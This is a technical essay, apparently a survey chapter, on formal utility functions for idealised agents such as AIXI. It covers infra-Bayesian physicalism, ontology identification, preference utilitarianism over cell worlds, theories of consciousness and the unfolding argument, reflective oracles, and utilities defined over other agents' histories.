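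The theory therefore requires preferences to be monotonic, meaning that running more programs never makes the universe worse. Suppose the only two programs are the experience of seeing a red room and the experience of seeing a green one. The agent may prefer either, but running both must be at least as good as running one, and running one must be at least as good as running neither. Under this requirement, no life is worse than nothing, whichever programs count as lives. An empty universe is the worst possible outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering never makes things worse.

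Kosoy considers this the strangest and most controversial part of the theory. It may mean that the theory is wrong or incomplete, or that humans are not physicalist agents. Kosoy also suggests that the universe can run only a limited number of programs, so a miserable life uses resources that could have supported a happy one. An agent would then have a reason to avoid creating misery even without giving it negative value, but this reason disappears if the resources would otherwise go unused.

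*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* argues that the problem goes beyond the physicalist version. Suppose an agent can give a child an ice cream, but only by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about everything it has not observed, so it assumes that quarks already contain a vast number of copies of this person suffering the same torture. If the badness of n identical tortures grows more slowly than n, one more makes little difference. For example, if the badness is √n, the first torture adds 1, but one more after 10²⁰ adds only 5 × 10^(−11). The agent doesn't assume that there are hidden copies of the ice cream, because those would be good, so the ice cream keeps its full value and the agent accepts the torture.

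The argument fails if every copy counts fully, but physicalist agents do not count copies because, according to Kosoy, the number of copies has no clear definition. Two servers in different rooms may seem to run two copies of a program, but it is harder to say how many copies there are when one computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors.

In reply to the critique, Kosoy says that monotonicity follows only if the agent allows that anything might be running somewhere. Kosoy makes this assumption because it gives the theory good mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the universe. These properties may matter for learning, but it is not yet known whether they are necessary.

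A commenter on the critique objects to assuming that unknown influences lead to the worst possible outcome when the situation is already terrible. Random changes usually damage a healthy body or a working city, but meteorites falling on a minefield would destroy some mines and make it safer. In a multiple-choice test with five options per question, someone who deliberately answers everything wrong scores 0%, while random guessing scores 20% on average. The commenter proposes setting the utility of a completely random state to zero and assuming that unknown influences push utility towards zero.

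*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the restriction by changing how the agent infers which programs are running. A program now counts as running only if the agent's hypothesis gives a reason why it must run. The agent can then be certain that a program is not running, so it can prefer a universe without that program.

A drawback of the change is that narrowing the agent's hypothesis can now add possibilities about which programs are running, which never happens in the original version. Suppose there is a single possible physical state and a program that outputs either 1 or 2. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the program counts as not running under the new version. If the hypothesis is then narrowed to an output of 1, the program counts as running, which had previously been ruled out.

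Kosoy still thinks the old principle contains a truth about learning, because an agent can learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that it isn't. Under the new version, an agent can want to prevent a life of suffering, but its confidence that no such life exists has to come partly from its initial assumptions.

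## Recognising valued things and conscious beings inside a program

An agent that wants to prevent a life of suffering must be able to tell which programs contain one. A program utility U(q, a) can depend on everything the program q computes, but that is only a long series of changing symbols, none of them labelled as a person in pain. One program might store the pain as a single number, while another spreads it over billions of simulated neurons. Designers need a rule that picks out the right symbols in every program AIXI considers.

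### Counting gliders in any universe

Gliders in the Game of Life are a good test case because they have an exact definition. A cell in the grid is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is on now and exactly two of its neighbours are. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears every four steps, shifted one cell diagonally.

Kosoy's *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* starts with an agent that lives in a Game of Life and wants gliders. Its utility is

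Σ βᵗ × n(t), summing over all steps t

where n(t) is the number of gliders at step t in the part of the grid that the agent can influence, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, a glider that lasts forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

Kosoy then drops the assumption that the world is a Game of Life. A universe is now any endless sequence of bits, and a fixed code f translates each sequence into a history of the grid, which may or may not follow the rules. The utility counts only gliders in cells that follow the rules, and subtracts a penalty for cells that break them:

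Σ βᵗ × [n(t) − γ × b(t)]

Here b(t) is the number of cells that break the rules at step t, and γ is a positive constant. Suppose γ = 0.1. An empty grid has utility 0, and a grid with one permanent glider has utility 10. If two cells elsewhere break the rules at every step, the utility of the glider grid drops to 8. In a random sequence, each cell breaks the rules half the time. The agent's influence spreads by at most one cell per step, so the region contains (2t + 1)² cells at step t, and the penalties add up to about 360.

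One commenter asks whether this function could recognise a Game of Life running on a home computer. Kosoy answers that it doesn't have to search for one. Let P be a program that prints a description of our universe, and let d be a short program that picks out the cell values in the computer's memory and prints them in the format f takes as input. Running d on the output of P is also a program, so the universal mixture already includes it. If d is 50 bits long, the combined program has 2^(−50) times the weight of P. Kosoy's agent takes into account every program whose output depends on the agent's decision, even if that program doesn't print the agent's percepts, so the agent has a reason to make gliders on the computer.

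AIXI's programs have to print percepts, so they would need to write the grid somewhere else, such as on a tape reserved for it. This makes it easier for the wrong programs to dominate. Suppose a 100-bit program runs the true world, and 20 more bits make it copy its Game of Life onto the reserved tape in the right format. Adding a different 12 bits instead makes it fill the tape with gliders whenever the agent presses a certain button. Both extended programs print the same percepts, so the 112-bit program always has 2⁸ = 256 times the weight of the 120-bit one. Unless some equally short program does the opposite, the agent will press the button rather than build gliders, even if building them would produce 200 times as many.

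### The choice of code

The same bits can look very different under different codes. In Kosoy's three examples, one code reads 0 as "off" and 1 as "on", another does the reverse, and a third turns a cell on if the number of 1s so far is odd. The bits 0110 become off-on-on-off under the first code, on-off-off-on under the second, and off-on-off-off under the third.

Kosoy argues that the choice of code matters little, because switching codes changes the weights of universes by a factor of at most about 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates between the codes (a factor of up to 1,024 for a 10-bit program). A second commenter replies that evidence can correct such a factor in predictions but not in utilities. Designers could even choose a code that makes the agent perform some simple, silly action. Kosoy accepts that the weights depend on the code, but only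 as strongly as they depend on the reference machine, and thinks choosing a reference machine is as arbitrary as choosing a utility function. This is a fair defence of the formula, but designers still have to make two arbitrary choices.

Another commenter asks why only the printed bits should count. A program that prints a late part of a universe's history has to compute all the earlier parts first, and whatever lived in them doesn't appear in the output. A program utility can count these earlier computations, but its designers have to decide whether it should.

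Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* relies on whether the universe runs the program that updates the cells, instead of on a code for whole universes. A patch of the grid's history counts as real if it includes every earlier cell that its cells depend on, and if the universe runs the update program on those cells with the recorded results. The agent judges the universe by the best real patch and assumes the worst about the rest of the grid. This approach shares the wider theory's drawback that running more programs can never make a universe worse.

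### Diamonds in an unknown physics

Gliders are unusual because nobody can discover that they are really made of something else. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the example of diamond. Designers can define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, but the agent's model of the world is a Turing machine and may contain nothing labelled as an atom. The ontology identification problem is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to in such a model. An ontology is the set of basic things a model is made of.

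Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* separates two difficulties. The designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents them. In an example of the first difficulty, the designers know about atoms but not about nuclear or quantum physics, and they restrict the agent to candidate worlds built entirely from classical atoms. Each atom has a type (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function measures diamond by counting the type-6 atoms whose list contains exactly four other type-6 atoms.

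The agent then sees the results of quantum experiments. None of its candidate models contains quantum particles, so the simplest remaining explanation is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's camera. The agent therefore tries to make diamonds in the imagined world around this computer. It ignores the diamonds in our world because, in its model, they are only data in the computer.

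Allowing every program as a candidate does not solve the problem. As Arbital points out, an agent behaves the same way whether it gives zero probability to worlds without basic carbon atoms or gives them all the same utility. AIXI's candidate programs include quantum worlds, but a function U(q, a) defined only in terms of type-6 atoms would give all of those worlds the same utility.

The obvious repair is to redefine carbon as any nucleus with six protons, but a new definition can also raise new questions of value. Carbon-14 has six protons and two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, and the original goal doesn't settle whether it counts. Arbital compares this to asking how much chimpanzees matter. Someone who has always valued whole human minds might learn that minds consist of parts, and that chimpanzees have only some of them. Knowing every fact about these parts would not settle how much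 chimpanzees matter.

Arbital suggests restricting candidate models to a language in which causes are easy to find, such as networks of variables that influence one another. The designers could then define diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. But a picture also has other causes, including the lamp and the camera, and the simplest network might simulate another program whose contents are just as hard to read. The agent could instead ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would have to find the programmers in its model.

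A commenter on the Arbital page thinks the problem comes from the toy example. They argue that a real agent would learn what a programmer is from its percepts, not from someone pointing to a part of its model, and could apply the same learning process again after a change of physics. This is a good reply for things the agent can encounter, but it helps less with a being that no percept could ever reveal, because the agent would have to extend the concept to cases unlike any it had learned from.

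### Matching descriptions to a learned model

Hibbard had already faced this problem with utilities based on a learned model. Designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can write the utility in terms of its states, but if they know nothing about it, they cannot define a model-based utility at all. They know the physical world only in part, so Hibbard's agent has to rely on their descriptions. For example, the agent might use John Smith's name and address, photographs and recordings to recognise him and tell whether he is healthy.

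Hibbard assumes that a matching algorithm exists and does not say how it would work. If the algorithm finds no match, the agent fails or keeps exploring. The match may change if the agent continues to learn. Hibbard proves that the resulting utility is computable if the model is of a suitable finite kind and the algorithm always halts, with or without a match.

A description can also match the wrong variable in an agent's model. In Hibbard's small world with three hidden variables, the agent had to guess "the environment variable that is not observed", which was r, a copy of the previous value of s. A model could predict the same observations by storing whether s has just changed instead of r, because anyone who knows s can work out either fact from the other. The description would then pick out that stored fact. Hibbard's agent avoids this because the rules using r are shorter, but in a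 model of the physical world, the shortest rules may not use the designers' concepts.

### Translating a utility into a new ontology

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) proposes a way to translate an agent's utility function when the agent replaces its model. Both models have finitely many hidden states. In each model, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A gives the probability of each percept in each state. The method looks for a map φ from each new state to an old state or to a probability distribution over old states. A new state's utility is the expected utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

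To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map ψ in the other direction. Ideally, one could predict the effect of an action in the new model by translating the state into the old model, applying the action there and translating the result back. The method therefore chooses φ and ψ to make the following total as small as possible:

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + the same terms with the two models exchanged

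The sum runs over the actions x, and the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the old and new models. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they are equal.

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It believes the corridor has four positions and wants to stand at the right end, but discovers that there are five. A computer search from ten random starting points found several solutions. The best one matched each new end with the same old end, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third positions, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every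 other position has 0, which is the desired result. If the agent had wanted to stand in the old third position, it would now value the new fourth at 1 and the middle at about 0.5.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. It could also reverse the agent's concern for a hidden being, because it requires φ to depend only on the structure of the models and not on the names of their states. Suppose the old model contains a patient who is permanently well or permanently ill and never affects any percept, and the new model contains two states of the same kind. Matching "well" with "ill" then gives the same perfect score as matching "well" with "well".

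### What a welfare function has to contain

The glider utility contains everything needed to find and count something in a program. A function that measures the welfare of conscious beings needs the same four parts:

- A reading of the program's run as events. For gliders, this is the code that turns bits into cells.
- A criterion that determines which events belong to a conscious being. For gliders, it is the five-cell pattern in cells that follow the rules.
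- A measure of how well each being's life is going. Every glider simply counts as 1.
- A rule for combining these numbers, such as the discounted sum over gliders.

Diamonds are hard to recognise inside a program because the agent needs a way to interpret the program and a criterion for what counts as a diamond. Conscious beings add the difficulty of measuring welfare, because some lives may be better than others, whereas all gliders are equally good.

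### Preferences in a grid of cells

*Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) is one of the most explicit attempts to supply all four parts. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economists had already formalised it, but they took a list of agents and their utility functions as given. Oesterheld starts from a world that consists only of cells, each in one of finitely many states, and a rule that determines the next state of the whole world.

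A structure is any finite set of cells together with their current states. It might be a person, a thermostat or an arbitrary scatter of cells. To find out what a structure wants, Oesterheld imagines that someone chose it in order to achieve a goal, and asks what the goal was likely to be. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a structure s at time i has the utility function u is

P(u | s, i) = P(s, i | u) × P(u) / P(s, i)

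Here P(s, i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal u would pick this structure at that time, and P(u) is higher for simpler goals. The formula reflects how we might study a strange organism. If the organism reliably brings about an outcome in many environments, it probably wants that outcome, unless the outcome would usually have happened anyway. For example, disorder tends to increase around every organism, but this is not evidence that organisms want disorder.

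The welfare of the structure is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by these probabilities, and the value of the world's whole history H is the sum over all times and structures:

Σ Σ Σ P(u | s, i) × u(H), summing over times i, structures s and utility functions u

For a small example, take a structure of three on-off cells, which has eight possible arrangements. Suppose there are only two candidate goals: keeping a room warm, with prior probability 0.1, and not caring about anything, with 0.9. Someone who wants a warm room would choose this arrangement with probability 1/2, because it works as a thermostat. Someone who does not care would choose it with probability 1/8. The probability that the structure wants warmth is therefore

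(0.1 × 1/2) / (0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/8) ≈ 0.31

If the first goal assigns utility 1 to a warm room and 0 to everything else, the thermostat's welfare is 0.31 when the room is warm. The other seven arrangements do not affect the temperature, but if someone who wants warmth chooses each of them with probability 1/14, each still has a probability of about 0.06 of having the first goal.

Oesterheld has no separate criterion of consciousness, because life, sentience and personhood are very hard to define as yes-or-no properties of a physical system. Every structure counts, on the assumption that meaningless ones have mostly constant utility functions, which make no difference to any comparison. Readers who think that only conscious beings have welfare will think this leaves out the main question.

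### Where the formula breaks down

Oesterheld acknowledges that the sum is incomputable, that it may diverge or depend on the order of its terms, and that it requires complete information about every particle. Two infinite histories can sometimes be compared by summing their differences term by term, but the order can matter there too. The term P(s, i | u) also requires an agreed theory of rational choice, which does not exist. Finally, the scale of each utility function is arbitrary, since u and 2u represent the same preferences but 2u counts for twice as much in the sum.

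Oesterheld also worries that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. For example, any set of cells counts as a structure, so a world of only 100 cells contains about 1.3 × 10³⁰ structures at every step. If each has a probability of just 10⁻²⁰ of wanting more cells to be on, together they outweigh a single being with a definite preference by roughly ten billion to one.

Overlapping structures cause a similar problem. Suppose one could leave out any combination of 20 particular cells from a creature without changing its apparent goals. The creature then contains 2²⁰ structures, or about a million, with the same apparent goals, and the sum includes each one. Creatures with more dispensable cells therefore count for more. Creatures that live longer also count for more, because the formula adds their satisfaction with the whole of history once for each step of their lives.

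These problems might be fixable, for instance by counting only the smallest structure in each overlapping group. But choosing a fix amounts to deciding which things are individuals.

### What different theories of consciousness look for

A criterion of consciousness would exclude most of these structures, but no agreed theory supplies one. According to functionalism, a mental state depends on its role, meaning what causes it and how it affects other states and behaviour. Integrated information theory (IIT), which Giulio Tononi developed, starts from axioms about what experience is like and derives a quantity, Φ, that measures how far a physical system's causal structure forms an integrated whole. On biological views, consciousness depends on processes found in living organisms, such as those that keep a body alive.

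Suppose the program q simulates a town atom by atom, and the town contains ordinary people and several machines that imitate people. Theories of consciousness disagree about which of them are conscious.

| System in the simulated town | Functionalism | IIT | Biological view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A detailed brain simulation on an ordinary computer | Yes | No | No |
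| Hardware wired like a brain, with the same feedback loops | Yes | Yes | No |
| A network with the same behaviour but no feedback | Depends on how finely one describes the function | No | No |

The entries for IIT rest partly on *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, which concludes that typical computer architectures cannot support consciousness even if they behave as we do. *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that the theory does not require living tissue, because any system with the right abstract network structure would be conscious.

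A program utility could follow any of the three theories here, because q contains every atom of the brains and the computers. Many programs contain much less, and AIXI favours short ones. A short program might predict what the townspeople say from general rules about how people talk. Such a program may still contain enough of their mental organisation to determine whether they are conscious if functionalism is true, but it lacks the relevant facts if IIT or a biological view is true, because it does not model neurons.

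If the world is literally a program running on some machine, and not just describable by one, then according to integrated information theory (IIT), consciousness would depend on the causal structure of that machine. The same program q could run on an ordinary computer or on hardware wired like a brain, and U(q, a) would be the same in both cases. To represent this difference, the utility function would need the machine as another argument.

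Experiments have not settled the matter. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of IIT and a functionalist rival, global neuronal workspace theory. Under the rival theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its other processes. Supporters of both theories helped design the test, which involved 256 participants, and the results challenged central predictions of each.

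*Conscious Causality, Observer–Observed Simultaneity, and the Problem of Time* recounts that a prominent group of researchers called IIT pseudoscience, partly because it implies that a grid of connected logic gates could be conscious even while inactive. A welfare function based on IIT would have to search a program for such grids as well as for people.

### The unfolding argument

In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues argued that no experiment could support causal structure theories, which hold that consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, whatever the system does. These theories include IIT and recurrent processing theory, which also requires feedback loops in the brain.

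The argument uses the fact that one can "unfold" a network with feedback into one without it. For example, a single unit can report whether it has received an odd number of 1s by combining each new bit with its own previous output, which requires a feedback loop. For the bits 1, 0, 1, its outputs are odd, odd, even. Three units in a row can do the same job without feedback. Each combines one of the bits with the result of the unit before it and passes the answer on. For inputs of any fixed length, the unfolded network gives the same outputs but needs more units.

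If IIT is true, a brain with feedback can be conscious, while an unfolded copy with the same behaviour cannot. But experimenters learn about other people's experiences from what they say and do, and the copy would say and do the same things, including reporting that it sees red whenever the original does. Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. Hanson and Walker's *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) argues that the problem arises because the process supposed to generate consciousness need not correlate with any particular behaviour.

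Like the experimenters, AIXI cannot tell a simulated brain from its unfolded copy if both lead to the same percepts, just as it cannot tell the empty and inhabited programs apart. A program utility can still assign different values to the brain and its copy, but its designers have to build in a theory of consciousness, and if they choose the wrong one, they cannot use later percepts to correct it.

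Restricting rewards to what an experiment could reveal, as Kosoy does, would have much the same effect as accepting the unfolding argument. Both rule out differences that never show in behaviour, Doerig and colleagues because science can't test them and Kosoy because an agent can't learn to pursue them. Someone could agree with both and still think it matters morally whether the unfolded copy feels anything.

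### Replies to the argument

Naotsugu Tsuchiya, Thomas Andrillon and Andrew Haun replied that consciousness science should move beyond functionalism and behaviourism. A defender of IIT can also point out that people know their own experience directly, without observing their own behaviour. Michael Herzog, Aaron Schurger and Doerig answered that first-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories. Their case is strong for public evidence, because people have to report such knowledge to share it, and the unfolded copy would make the same report. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) still cites this answer, along with a recent article in *Nature Neuroscience* on what makes a theory of consciousness unscientific.

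*When philosophical nuance matters* questions whether IIT and recurrent processing theory contrast with functionalism. Both allow different materials to support the same conscious state, so they could count as functionalist theories that describe function in fine detail. Proponents of the unfolding argument describe function more coarsely. On this view, the dispute is partly about how much of a system's inner working belongs to its function, and designers who choose functionalism still have to decide how finely to describe function.

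*Time consciousness* raises a different objection. Unfolding preserves the input at one moment and the output at a later one, but it replaces a process that repeats in the same units with one that passes through many layers. The paper treats whether perception is continuous or discrete as central to the dispute, and notes that Doerig and colleagues favour discrete perception. If the process between input and output matters to experience, matching inputs and outputs do not show that two systems are equally conscious. This weakens the case for calling IIT false, but not the claim that behaviour cannot confirm the theory.

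Johannes Kleiner and Erik Hoel turned the argument into a wider dilemma in *Falsification and consciousness* (2020). To test a theory, experimenters compare its predictions from a system's internal workings with their own inferences from the system's reports. If the internal workings can vary while the reports stay the same, some possible system will contradict the theory. If the internal workings can never vary independently of the reports, no experiment could contradict the theory. This second problem affects theories that define consciousness by behaviour. *No Substitute for Functionalism* (2020) replies that a broad class of functionalist theories escapes the first half of the dilemma. If Kleiner and Hoel are right, designers cannot avoid untestable assumptions just by replacing IIT with a theory based on behaviour.

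### Too many minds

One problem for functionalism is that the right organisation might be found almost anywhere. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton without inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and a rock passes through four slightly different physical states. If we let A mean "state 1 or state 3" and B mean "state 2 or state 4", the rock has gone through A, B, A, B. If Putnam is right, and having a mind only requires implementing the right automaton, then every rock has every mind that an automaton without inputs could produce.

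A program that only counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on produces a different number at each step. A long enough table can translate these numbers into the successive brain states of a person in agony, or of someone enjoying a holiday. A welfare function that accepted any such table would count both people as present in almost every program.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements an automaton only if it would also have made the right transitions from other states. Putnam's reading of the rock does not cover what would have happened if the rock had started in B. Chalmers showed that this condition alone is too weak, because any object with a clock and a dial can meet it for automata without inputs. The dial selects the starting state and the clock counts the steps. In a program, a counter and an unused memory cell would be enough. Chalmers therefore also required the states to have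 many components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system and affect the others in the right way. A counter lacks the billions of such components that a brain has.

A program utility is well suited to this test because, given q, one can stop the run, change one part of the memory and see how the other parts respond. Suppose one program simulates a brain and another plays back a recording of the same brain states. If we alter a neuron at step 10 in both, its neighbours react at step 11 in the simulation, but the rest of the recording continues as before. A utility that depended only on the original sequence of brain states would assign both programs the same value.

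Kosoy and Appel's theory uses a similar condition, under which a program counts as running only if the world would look different had its output been different. This condition requires infra-Bayesian beliefs. An ordinary Bayesian agent that is certain of a program's output cannot work out what the world would look like if the output were different, so almost every program would count as running. In Kosoy's example, such an agent would always conclude that the universe is running 2 + 2.

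Weighting by description length, as in UDASSA, would also limit the number of minds. For example, a table that turns a counter into a million brain states would take millions of bits, so its weight would be negligible. Kosoy's glider utility already does something similar with readings. Kosoy compares the result to the novelist Greg Egan's "dust theory", in which scattered events can add up to a mind.

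But a translation can also be short if it ignores the program and simulates a mind itself. Suppose this takes 300 bits. The simulated mind then appears in every program, even an empty one, with weight 2^(−300). This does no harm if the mind is the same whatever the agent does, because it adds the same amount to every option. With perhaps 10 more bits, however, the translation could make the mind happy only if the agent presses a button. This matters little if a translation can find real people in 50 bits, because that translation has 2²⁶⁰ times the weight of the fake one. But if finding a person among simulated quantum fields takes 400 bits, the fake translation has 2⁹⁰ times the weight of the genuine one, and the agent will press the button.

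## Utilities defined on the histories of other agents

Wyeth's list suggests a way to avoid searching programs for minds. Some environments contain other agents as powerful as the agent itself, each with its own history of actions and percepts. A "cosmopolitan" utility function would depend only on those histories. A history is already a list of symbols in a known format, so the function would not need to interpret atoms or cells.

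### Why AIXI has no equals

AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, all of which are easier to compute than AIXI itself. This excludes any environment containing a second AIXI, because computing that environment would require computing the second agent's actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, compares AIXI to something made of a more powerful kind of stuff than its environment. If people are computable, AIXI's hypotheses can include them. But none of its hypotheses correctly describes a world containing another AIXI, and its predictions there are not guaranteed to converge to the truth.

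Adding the missing environments one at a time does not help. Suppose two agents each have a list of policies that the other might follow. Adding agent 1's best policy to agent 2's list changes agent 2's beliefs, and may change its best policy too. That new policy may be missing from agent 1's list, and adding it may change agent 1's best policy again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the list has to already contain the best policies of agents whose beliefs are based on that same list.

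The grain of truth problem is to find a large list of this kind. The name comes from a 1993 result by the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer about infinitely repeated games. If every player assigns positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

For a long time, only small examples were known. One uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The example is a list of policies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies the opponent is using, a best reply is also on the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike,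 Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that this is no longer true if the list also includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

A halting oracle would not be enough either, because a machine with one can predict ordinary machines but not, in general, other machines with the same oracle.

### An oracle for machines that use the oracle

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposed a different kind of oracle. It takes a machine M and a probability p, and answers whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may flip coins and query the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

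The random answers prevent a version of the liar paradox. A machine could query the oracle on whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then do the opposite, outputting 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. Let y be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − y. If y were below 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes, making y equal to 1. If y were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, making y equal to 0. Only y = 1/2 is consistent, because the machine then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the case in which the oracle may answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the conditions for all such machines at once.

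Machines that may run forever need an extra rule. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never outputs anything. In Leike and colleagues' version, the oracle may treat the probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5, so it divides the missing 0.2 arbitrarily between the two outputs. Every candidate environment then becomes a measure, so no history ends early and designers do not have to choose a utility for histories that do.

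With such an oracle, one can build a list of environments that includes worlds containing the agent's equals:

1. To find a probability, a machine asks whether it is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1,024.
2. The list contains every environment that a machine with the oracle can produce. A machine with the oracle can also compute predictions from a weighted mixture of the whole list, so the agent's belief distribution is itself on the list.
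3. To choose between actions a and b, whose expected values V(a) and V(b) lie between 0 and 1, the agent asks about a machine that outputs 1 with probability [V(a) − V(b) + 1]/2. This is above 1/2 exactly when a is better. With more actions, the agent compares the best one so far with the next.
4. A machine with the oracle can therefore compute the agent's best policy. It can also compute a world in which several such agents interact, so that world is on the list.

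The third step also removes a difficulty with AIXI, whose best policy is harder to compute because actions can tie. Here, when two actions tie, the oracle may answer at random, and either answer gives a best action.

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Two deterministic players cannot both predict each other correctly and play to win, because the loser would want to switch. If both use the same reflective oracle, each shows heads with probability 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose their actions by querying a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle.

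### Agents that learn about their equals

Leike and colleagues showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable. Their algorithm drafts rounded answers to the first k queries and checks them by running the machines for k steps. It then extends the draft to the next query with greater precision, and revises earlier answers if no extension passes the check. There are only finitely many possible drafts at each stage, so the early answers eventually settle. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this gives the reflective version of AIXI a better computability result than anyone has proved for AIXI itself. They also note the serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computing power.

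The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve it for players who know the game but not each other's strategies. Ordinary Bayesian players who do not know the game either may never explore enough to learn it. For this case the paper uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then picks again. For any margin ε, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of the best reply to the others then approaches 1, even if the players do not know at the start that anyone else exists.

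These results assume that all players use the same reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for real people, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Their hypotheses are whole universes that contain the agent. The paper introduces an oracle that answers questions about the agents' own universal mixture, such as whether it gives the next symbol a probability greater than p. Unlike a reflective oracle, it adds nothing for machines that never produce output. But the agents must then all share one prior and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

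Because such an agent predicts itself, its choice can be evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as fixed defects, because this gains it 2 if the other cooperates and 1 if the other defects. A self-predicting agent may assign probability 0.9 to the other making the same choice as itself. It then expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 from defecting, so it cooperates. It does this for its own reward, and would have no such reason to help an agent unlike itself.

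### A utility for two agents

Wyeth's list gives no formula for a cosmopolitan utility. The simplest is a sum. If h₁ and h₂ are the histories of two agents in the same world, and u₁ and u₂ are their history utilities, then

u(h₁, h₂) = u₁(h₁) + u₂(h₂)

Let σ be a rule that gives the probabilities of both agents' percepts after any actions by the two of them. Agent 1 knows neither σ nor agent 2's policy π₂, so it gives each pair (σ, π₂) a weight w(σ, π₂). The expected value of its own policy π₁ is

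V(π₁) = Σ w(σ, π₂) × P(h₁, h₂ | σ, π₁, π₂) × [u₁(h₁) + u₂(h₂)], summing over all pairs (σ, π₂) and all pairs of histories

For example, agent 1 can keep a parcel, for a reward of 1/5, or send it to a friend, who gets a reward of 1 if it arrives. Agent 1 will never learn whether it arrived. If agent 1 thinks the parcel will arrive with probability q, sending is worth q and keeping is worth 1/5, so it sends the parcel whenever q is above 1/5. An agent that counts only its own rewards always keeps the parcel.

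No environment utility u(μ, h) can represent this preference, because the world where the parcel arrives and the world where it is lost are the same environment μ, just as the empty and inhabited programs are. This also means agent 1 can never improve its estimate of q. The convergence results for Thompson sampling do not help, because they are about rewards that each agent perceives itself.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the two rewards add up to 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if only one does and 2 if neither does. An agent that maximises this sum cooperates regardless of what it expects the other to do or whether the two are similar.

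The sum need not make the agent harder to compute. Every factor in the formula is limit computable if lifetimes are finite, u₁ and u₂ are bounded and computable, and the reflective oracle is limit computable. By the earlier argument for adding up candidates, V(π₁) is then limit computable, and so is a near-optimal policy. This result is derived from the published results but is not itself a published theorem.

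### Oracle calls do not mark out agents

The formula assumes a list of the agents in the world, with separate percepts for each. Wyeth and colleagues allow an agent's hypotheses to take either of two forms. A hypothesis can combine a game with the other players' strategies, in which case the list of players is given. It can also be a whole environment, which need not separate an opponent from the rest of the world. The second form lets agents start out unaware of each other, but the utility function must then include a way to identify the other agents and their histories. Fallenstein and colleagues wanted players to be an ordinary part of the world. This is an advantage for a theory of games, but a cosmopolitan utility needs labels showing which parts of the world are agents, and this approach removes them.

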